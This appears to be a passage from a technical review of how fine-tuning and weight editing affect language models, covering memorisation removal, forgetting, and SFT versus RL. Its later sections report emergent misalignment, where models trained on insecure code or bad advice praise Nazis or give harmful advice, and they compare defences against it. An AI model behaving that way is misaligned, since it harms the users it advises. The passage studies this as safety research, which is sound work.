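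Neither side has shown the effect of adding equal amounts of noise to the high-variance and low-variance directions of a layer's outputs, which would be the fairest test of Ren and colleagues' theory. For now, the evidence favours the view that edits along rarely used input directions do little damage, as long as the sample of inputs covers everything worth protecting. Kwon and colleagues' Wikipedia sample contained little maths, and COAST's weighting also depends on what its sample covers.

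### A side-effect test at three distances

Work on memorised text is a good model for how to look for damage. A language model given "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" may continue with the rest of Jane Austen's sentence, and may reproduce private or copyrighted text in the same way. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, try to stop a model from continuing a given passage. The target property is only that the old continuation no longer appears, because there is no new fact to insert.

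The feed-forward part of a layer adds up contributions aᵢvᵢ from thousands of neurons, where aᵢ depends on the input and the output vector vᵢ is fixed. Setting aᵢ to zero would remove everything the neuron does. Output vector editing (OVE) changes vᵢ instead, aiming to alter its effect on one token's score and leave its effect on all other tokens alone. If U has one column for each token in the vocabulary, u is the target token's column and δ is the requested change in its score, the least-squares solution is

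Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u.

This has the same form as the minimal change in the first section, with UUᵀ in place of Σ. Because it is a compromise across the whole vocabulary, it makes only a fraction c = uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u of the requested change.

OVE specifies a very large change, which multiplies the neuron's original contribution to the target token by 1 − 21c. If c is 0.02, 58% of the contribution remains. If c is 0.2, the contribution changes sign and becomes more than three times as strong. Some words are therefore much easier to suppress than others. The main version of OVE searches the passage for positions with the most predicted suppression for the least weight change.

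Hakimi and colleagues tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced. They tried to recover each passage by generating 21 outputs, using several ways of choosing words. When OVE made at most five vector changes per passage, 24% remained recoverable, compared with 32% for an older method, REVS, which made about 376 changes. Allowing OVE 20 changes cut its figure to 2%. Testing only the model's single most likely continuation would have reversed the ranking, with 15% recoverable after OVE and 13% after REVS.

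They then looked for side effects at three distances from the edit:

- other contexts where the right next word is one that the edit suppressed
- random text, where they measured the KL divergence between next-token probabilities before and after
- general text prediction and three question-answering or reasoning benchmarks

With five changes per passage, benchmark scores moved by less than 0.4 points, so an engineer who ran only benchmarks would have concluded that the edit had almost no side effects. The effects on random text were also small. But in the closest contexts, the model got 19.3% of its previously correct predictions wrong, compared with 4.1% for REVS. With 20 changes per passage, it got 53.3% wrong.

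Those figures were measured with the original weights restored between passages. When Hakimi and colleagues let the edits accumulate, broader damage appeared and grew suddenly. The table shows averages over three orderings of the same 100 passages, with five changes per passage for OVE. The original model's perplexity was 16.6.

| Edits kept | Rise in perplexity, OVE | Rise in perplexity, REVS | Change in question answering, OVE | Change in question answering, REVS |
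|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.01 | +0.2 points | 0 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 0.98 | −1.3 points | −1.2 points |
| 100 | 52.88 | 2.10 | −15.3 points | −0.8 points |

The damage depended heavily on the order of the edits. After the same 100 passages, OVE raised perplexity by 1.5 in one ordering and by 108 in another. A test that stopped at 50 edits, or used only one favorable ordering, would not have revealed the collapse.

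## Fine-tuning that stays close to the original model

Knowledge editors calculate a change to the weights directly, whereas fine-tuning changes them through thousands of small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on new examples. An ordinary training objective does not penalize damage to the model's other abilities. Researchers call this damage forgetting and usually measure it as the average loss of accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the new task.

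One way to discourage forgetting is to add a penalty to the objective:

minimise L(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀).

Here L is the loss on the new examples, θ₀ holds the original weights, and λ sets how strongly moving away from them is penalized. D can measure the distance between weights, activations or output probabilities. LoRA restricts the form of the change instead of adding a penalty.

| What stays close | Penalty or restriction |
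|---|---|
| Weights (elastic weight consolidation) | D = Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² |
| Weights (LoRA) | Each changed matrix equals W₀ + BA, where BA has low rank |
| Activations | D = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over chosen inputs x |
| Output probabilities | D = average KL divergence from the original model over chosen inputs x |

### Pricing each weight

*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method that penalizes changes most heavily for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Each weight's penalty is scaled by Fᵢ, its Fisher value on the old data. FisherEdit uses the same kind of penalty for knowledge edits.

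Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show where such a penalty comes from. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on an old task is zero at θ₀. It can't be negative, so its slope there is zero too, and for small changes the KL is about

½(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀),

where F is the full Fisher matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of F. It therefore approximates a KL penalty on old data, with the same limits as FisherEdit.

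EWC now appears mostly as a baseline in papers that propose other methods. *GAIN* (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on one domain of text after another. With EWC's λ at 1,000, the model became 3.3% worse on the earlier domains. With λ at 100,000, it became 11.7% better on them but learned less about the new ones, and the paper's own method did better than that setting on both the earlier and the new domains. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that EWC reduced forgetting only by severely limiting new learning. Both papers propose competing methods, and EWC may not have been tuned as carefully as those methods were.

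### A low-rank change can still be large

LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W₀. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many directions the matrix can change in, but not the size of the change.

A 2024 study concluded that models fine-tuned with LoRA learn less and forget less than fully fine-tuned ones. Some recent tests support this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with other methods that train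 few parameters, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

But LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces the 2024 result when each method uses only the learning rate that is best for the new task. With a range of learning rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text at a fixed, low learning rate. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

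*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) supports the same point with results from a larger model. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 5,000 invented news stories. The first three trained versions use the learning rate that gave the best score on the new facts.

| Training | New facts | Instruction following | Maths | Code |
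|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Full fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |

Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate did slightly better than LoRA on every measure. LoRA might also have improved if its learning rate had been tuned, but the low rank by itself doesn't seem to be what protects the model.

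Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, give a more specific explanation of forgetting. Above a certain strength, a LoRA update gives a matrix a new leading singular direction, nearly perpendicular to all its old ones. When they compared updates of equal size, the forgetting came from the layers that had crossed this threshold. Keeping updates below it cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task. This fits the noise experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which damaging a matrix's strongest directions did the most harm.

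### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at equal skill

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it produces itself. RL makes answers with high rewards more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much a model forgets under each method when both methods reach the same performance on a new task.

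They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new skill and scores on unrelated benchmarks. With RL, those scores barely fell as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell substantially, most of all for maths, where even small gains came with large drops.

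Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and can learn from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while an offline method that learned from fixed examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. The difference between RL and SFT therefore seemed to come from the on-policy data rather than the wrong answers.

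### Why keeping correct samples changes so little

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Throwing away the wrong samples leaves the two correct answers at 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the original as measured by KL(new ‖ old).

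The proof is short. Let p be the original distribution, p(S) the total probability it gives to correct answers, and p_S what remains after discarding the wrong ones. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p(S).

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals p_S, so the KL is smallest there. In the example, the minimum is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. SFT examples that always give the rarer correct answer would also teach the model to be right every time, but the KL would be 2.30. Minimizing the KL under this condition is the problem that Khalifa and colleagues solved, except that the condition now applies to every text instead of half of them.

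RL doesn't jump to p_S in one step. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as repeating two moves, which are to keep the correct samples and then fit the model to them. Their theorem says that this converges to the always-correct model with the least KL(new ‖ old), provided that:

- there are finitely many answers, each either right or wrong
- the possible models form an exponential family in which every answer has some probability
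- at least one model in that family is always correct
- any errors in the fitting steps have a finite total

Read strictly, the second and third conditions contradict each other, because a model that gives wrong answers some probability can't always be correct, so the theorem can at best describe a limit that training approaches. Neural networks also generally aren't exponential families, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect RL to stay close to the original model, but doesn't guarantee it for a language model.

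### Oracle labels that let SFT forget less than RL

If closeness to the original model is what protects old skills, SFT should do just as well on examples chosen to be close to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier, where they could calculate the closest examples exactly.

The classifier first learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The classifier was then fine-tuned on digits alone and tested to measure how much it had forgotten about clothing.

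One set of SFT labels was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. These labels are all correct but far from the classifier's original predictions. If it had originally spread its probability evenly over the five even labels, always predicting 0 would give a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6, from those predictions. The "oracle" labels came from the correct distribution closest to the original classifier's predictions, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained classifier roughly matched RL. In this experiment, forgetting depended on the distribution the classifier learned, regardless of which algorithm was used to train it.

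The lemma minimises KL(new ‖ old), but the oracle minimises KL(old ‖ new), which is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out a label that the old one allowed. Letting wrong labels keep a tiny probability keeps the divergence finite. Minimising either direction then preserves the original proportions among the correct labels.

### Which measure of change predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues used the same classifier to compare the measures in this field directly. They fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

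| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new), which they call forward KL | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ old), reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The output distances were measured on the new task. All these figures come from the small image classifier. In the language-model experiments, forward KL had an R² of 0.71, and the table has no language-model figures for weights or activations.

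The poor result for plain weight change is unsurprising. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The Fisher-weighted measure's poor result is more puzzling, because the measure used inputs from the old task and so should approximate the old-task KL. The changes may have been too large for the approximation to hold, or interactions between weights may have mattered.

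Activation change predicted forgetting poorly because the same amount of change went with different amounts of forgetting under RL and SFT. This is discouraging for penalties on activation change, an older approach that tries to preserve the features a network has learned, though such a penalty could still help even if activation change is an imperfect predictor. In the language models, activations on Wikipedia paragraphs stayed much closer to the original after RL (similarity score 0.94) than after SFT (0.56).

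### A weaker link in *Retaining by Doing*

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT. Training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions with SFT raised its accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks.

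They agree that on-policy data is the reason, but found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. Its square, 0.27, can be compared with the earlier 0.71, though 0.27 comes from a straight-line fit and 0.71 from a curve. The table shows their results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with the average drop on other tasks followed by the KL in each cell. "Self-SFT" means training on correct answers that the original model produced before training, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

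| New task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3.0 points, 25.0 | 6.2 points, 47.8 | 0.6 points, 1.5 |
| MMLU | 14.0 points, 3.0 | 11.9 points, 9.2 | 0.5 points, 0.4 |
| Countdown | 19.5 points, 896.1 | 29.5 points, 846.6 | 0.9 points, 34.9 |

Within each row, RL has both the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But on MMLU, SFT had three times the KL of Self-SFT and caused slightly less forgetting. KL tracks forgetting even less well between rows. RL on Countdown had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points, while Self-SFT on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14. Longer answers probably explain some of this mismatch, because KL adds up over tokens.

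Self-SFT trains on exactly the samples that the lemma recommends, but the model still forgot a lot, which is also a problem for a simple reading of the lemma. Fitting a model to those samples for two epochs evidently doesn't leave it at the nearest correct distribution. Generating fresh samples at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and RL with a model that has one peak of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT moved probability from the old peak to cover the new target, while RL shifted the new peak and left the old one mostly unchanged. RL also forgot when the target was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves an extreme version, in which SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero. But these models have no prompts, so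 the peaks share the same total probability. In a language model, raising the probability of one answer to a chemistry question doesn't have to lower the probability of answers to coding questions.

### Learning rates and other tests from 2026

The strongest challenge came in November 2026, when Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier comparisons made SFT look bad by using overly aggressive settings. They repeated the MMLU experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the worst case for SFT in Chen and colleagues' results. With different learning-rate and batch-size settings, SFT matched RL on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, gentler settings reduced the gain in the new skill by 1 point and the loss of old skills by 9 points.

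They then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the example answer and used to guide the model's own attempts. They chose the settings that gave the highest sum of new-task gain and retained ability.

| New task | SFT: gain, forgetting | SDFT: gain, forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6, 1.4 points | 37.0, 3.2 points |
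| US bar exam | 23.3, 9.9 points | 26.7, 5.4 points |

SFT and SDFT were about equal on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training still seems to help, but SFT doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied learning rates and batch sizes, so the disagreement isn't fully explained. They used a smaller model and may not have tried the gentlest settings.

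These results don't refute the link between KL and forgetting, because a lower learning rate probably also keeps KL lower. But they add to the evidence against weight distance. Joshi and colleagues tracked three measures of how far the weights had moved, and none differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it.

The choice of example answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers from a larger Qwen model. Gemma forgot much more broadly, presumably because the answers were less like its own. The Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions.

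Direct tests of whether KL predicts forgetting have given mixed results. In *GFT* (2026), which supports the link, SFT showed both the largest KL and the most forgetting on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the change in old-task accuracy had a rank correlation of only −0.19 with reverse KL per token and −0.48 with reverse KL per answer. But average old-task accuracy never changed by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting to predict.

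Their results also show that which model moved further from the original can depend on whether KL is measured per token or per answer. One model trained on logic puzzles had a KL of 4.10 per token, the highest in the study, but its answers were 5 tokens long, so the total per answer was 20.6. A model trained on maths had a KL of 0.09 per token, but its answers were 553 tokens long and the total was 40.4.

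In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that a model kept more of its old ability after RL than after SFT, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. After RL, 68% of the original attention heads involved in the task were still active, compared with 52% after SFT. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured KL on the old tasks and not the new one, started the RL run from the SFT model, and studied only one model, with 3 billion parameters.

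### What KL on the new task can miss

Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task because nobody can list all of a language model's old tasks, which include nearly everything people use it for. The new task's prompts are already available, so an engineer can monitor the KL during training. However, the reference distribution contains none of the behaviour the engineer wants to protect.

Fine-tuned models can have the same KL divergence from the original model on the new task but differ in how much their old-task outputs change. Suppose a model has two weights, and its score is the dot product of those weights with the input. Every new-task input is (1, 0), and every old-task input is (1, 1). Changing the weights by (1, 0), (1, −1) or (1, 5) raises the new-task score by 1 in each case, so the KL divergence on the new task is identical. The old-task score changes by 1, 0 and 6, respectively.

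But gradient descent on inputs of (1, 0) never updates the second weight. It can only produce the first of these changes or a multiple of it, so in this model the new-task KL would predict the old-task change perfectly. Training runs that share a network and a task may be similarly restricted. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger KL on digits also tended to point more in the direction of higher error on clothing. Comparisons across tasks lack this restriction, which may be why Chen and colleagues found a weaker link.

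Fine-tuning can also be designed to break the link between KL and forgetting. *CRAFT* (2026) keeps a smaller share of an update when its new-task KL is large. As a result, forgetting fell as that KL rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65 over 11 tasks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is KL on the old tasks, and they prove a bound. If rewards on an old task vary by at most B, answers have up to H tokens, and K is the average KL(old ‖ new) per token on text that the old model writes for that task, then

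change in average reward ≤ B√(HK/2).

If answers are 100 tokens long and scored as right or wrong, a K of 0.0002 limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points. At a K of 0.02, the limit is 100 points, which any change would satisfy. KL measured on the new task gives no similar bound unless the new prompts resemble the old ones.

This matters for KL-penalised RL, which maximises

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ old)

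and usually measures the KL on new-task prompts. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks. RL forgot badly there, and the usual penalty slowed new learning without preventing it. A low new-task KL can be a sign that little has gone wrong, and yet forcing it down may not protect the old tasks.

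### Penalising KL on old data

Marek and colleagues put the penalty on old data instead. They train on

(loss on new examples) + λ · (average KL(old ‖ new) on old text).

If the original training data isn't available, the model can generate a substitute. Researchers give it only the token that marks the start of a text and let it continue, much as Kwon and colleagues did to improve the second-moment matrix for knowledge editing. With this generated text, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Text from another model's training data worked equally well.

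The penalty has to be on KL, however. Adding the other model's data to the training set without this penalty made forgetting worse than using no protection. Marek and colleagues suggest that the added data forced the model to learn another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only keeps its predictions close to the original ones.

Mixing old text into the training data also avoids many of the extra training steps that a low learning rate requires. In experiments with small models, once the learning rate was already low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same skill. With old text mixed in, a model could learn at a high rate without the usual forgetting.

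The penalty can't increase a model's capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues found that a model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, couldn't learn more Spanish without losing English at any value of λ they tried. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn more Spanish without that loss.

Their test of Llama also covered only knowledge. In the news-story experiment above, training did the most damage to instruction following, maths and code. *Updating Parametric Knowledge* attributes this to the fragility of skills learned late in training.

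Text that a model generates from only a start token looks like web pages and articles, with few conversations or refusals. It is an open question whether the KL penalty would protect how the model converses and refuses requests. This matters for using KL penalties against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples.

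## Narrow training data that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can erode old skills. It can also add behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data, and emergent misalignment is the best-known case of this.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the models everyday questions, some answers praised the Nazis, and one suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom.

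The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. The fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only about 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). A loss of refusals doesn't explain the effect. The fine-tuned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

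Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment on the standard questions. They suggested that when a user requests flawed code, the request explains the flaws without any malice on the assistant's part, so training on it is less likely to make the model malicious elsewhere.

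Later tests found that the second control, the educational version, can also produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues put the standard questions inside a classroom framing that resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version and found no benefit from the educational framing, with misalignment rates of 1.8–5.2% for the plain insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for the educational version.

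The effect also varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training domain. The average change, as a share of the largest possible increase, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Some of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, since it also dropped almost 7 points on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual architecture, because LoRA changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers.

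A single misalignment rate can miss large changes in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the same scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Surface features of the data, such as answer length, matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The good advice seemed to make the model resistant to the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

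### When the smaller change is the broader one

Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a model trained on insecure code can also give bad advice about boredom, even though nothing in the training examples requires it. As *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, general misalignment takes a smaller change in parameter norm than misalignment in one domain only, and is also a more stable solution.

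A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is the dot product of two weights and two input features. Every question has the first feature, but only medical questions have the second, so medical questions are (1, 0.5) and all others are (1, 0). Training on bad medical advice has to raise this tendency by 1 for medical questions.

| Change to the weights | Length | Effect on medical questions | Effect on other questions |
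|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shortest that leaves other questions alone: (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow change is more than twice as long as the broad one because it can use only the weaker feature. Minimising the length of the weight change therefore selects the broad change, which spreads to every other subject. Weighting the change by the second-moment matrix of the other questions reverses the order, because the narrow change then scores 0 and the broad one scores 0.64.

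The example also suggests why the broad solution might be more stable. Each training step on medical questions moves the weights along (1, 0.5), so the shared weight moves twice as far as the medical one. A model that started at the narrow solution would drift towards the broad one if training continued. Soligo and colleagues found something similar in practice. A KL penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a little more training without the penalty.

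Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the idea that ordinary training favours the broad solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. No schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. This test varied only the schedule, so other changes to the training might still find a narrower solution.

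Nadaf's experiments suggest that the original model can easily be made to show the broad behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. With these directions added to its activations, the original model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

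When the same directions were removed from the activations throughout training on bad advice, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the score for the narrow behaviour also fell, from 0.90 to zero, so the intervention didn't remove the broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour. It may have prevented the model from acting as a bad adviser on any subject.

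The size of the weight change was a poor guide to its effects here. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it after training didn't reduce broad misalignment. Nadaf suspects that these edits targeted the wrong weight directions. If so, it may still be possible to remove the broad behaviour from the weights, but nobody has yet found which directions to edit.

The smallest weight change that fits a narrow dataset can be the one that alters behaviour most widely, but it doesn't have to be. In the example, if the medical feature were stronger than the shared one, the smallest change would affect other questions much less. Adding something to the training can also change which solution is easiest to reach.

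### Five defences against the spread

Kaczér and colleagues compared five such additions. They trained Qwen2.5 models on subtly bad code or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples in each dataset. The defences work as follows:

- A KL penalty adds 0.1 times the KL divergence between the trained and original models' predictions, measured on the bad examples themselves.
- A penalty on activation movement, called LDIFS, adds the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.
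- Preventive steering adds an "evil" steering vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already makes bad answers more likely, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the examples.
- Inoculation prompting does much the same in words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and the prompt is absent when people use the model.
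- Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless question-and-answer examples, here an extra 5%.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to choose the harmless examples. They score each one by how much worse a misaligned model predicts its answer than the original model does:

score = (L_misaligned − L_original) / (L_original + ε).

L is the average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity), and ε is a small number that stops answers with an unusually low L_original from dominating. An example scores about 0.5 if its loss is 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned one, and about 0.1 if the losses are 2.0 and 2.2. The first example is more useful because training on it counteracts misalignment more strongly.

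The method averages L_misaligned over several misaligned models, none of them trained on the dataset it defends against. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on so many refusals made general answers less coherent, so the final version filters refusals out.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four datasets. Misalignment within the training domain shows whether the model still learned its narrow task. Giving bad advice is not a useful task, but a defence that stops the model learning it might also block harmless customisation.

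| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
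| Interleaving, examples chosen by perplexity gap | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The chosen examples were the best at preventing the broad change while keeping the narrow one, removing about 95% of the broad misalignment without reducing narrow learning. They worked even for insecure code, although the misaligned models used to choose them had been fine-tuned only on legal, medical and security advice. Random examples removed nearly as much misalignment but left more answers incoherent. The KL penalty and preventive steering gave far more coherent answers than interleaving but reduced narrow learning considerably.

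The activation penalty had almost no effect, even on narrow learning, so it is hard to tell whether activation distance is the wrong thing to penalise or the penalty was too weak. Inoculation prompting did little for this model, but Kaczér and colleagues report that it worked well on the 32-billion-parameter model, where it also prevented narrow misalignment. Each figure for each dataset comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

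### What the defences did to harmless tasks

A defence also must not interfere with ordinary training. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task in which operators swap meanings, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication. They also trained models to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school-level maths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with algebra scores averaged over the three levels with swapped operators.

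| Training | Swapped operators | Faroese | Maths with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3 | 0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Activation penalty | 34.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Preventive steering | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, chosen examples | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

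With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators, although it did well on the same task with ordinary operators. Kaczér and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages any large change in behaviour, harmful or not, and that the correct answers with swapped operators are very unlikely under the original model.

This explanation is probably broadly right, but it doesn't account for a total failure. For a single token, the probabilities that minimise the usual training loss plus 0.1 · KL(old ‖ new) still give the new answer at least 1/1.1, or 91%. The penalty may have been stronger than its weight of 0.1 suggests, for instance if the code summed it over tokens. The Faroese result also shows that the penalty doesn't always interfere with learning a new task.

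Preventive steering did no harm in supervised training, but it left the model worse at maths than before when used with reinforcement learning. There the model learns from its own answers, and the added vector was presumably making those answers bad. A weaker vector only stopped the model from improving.

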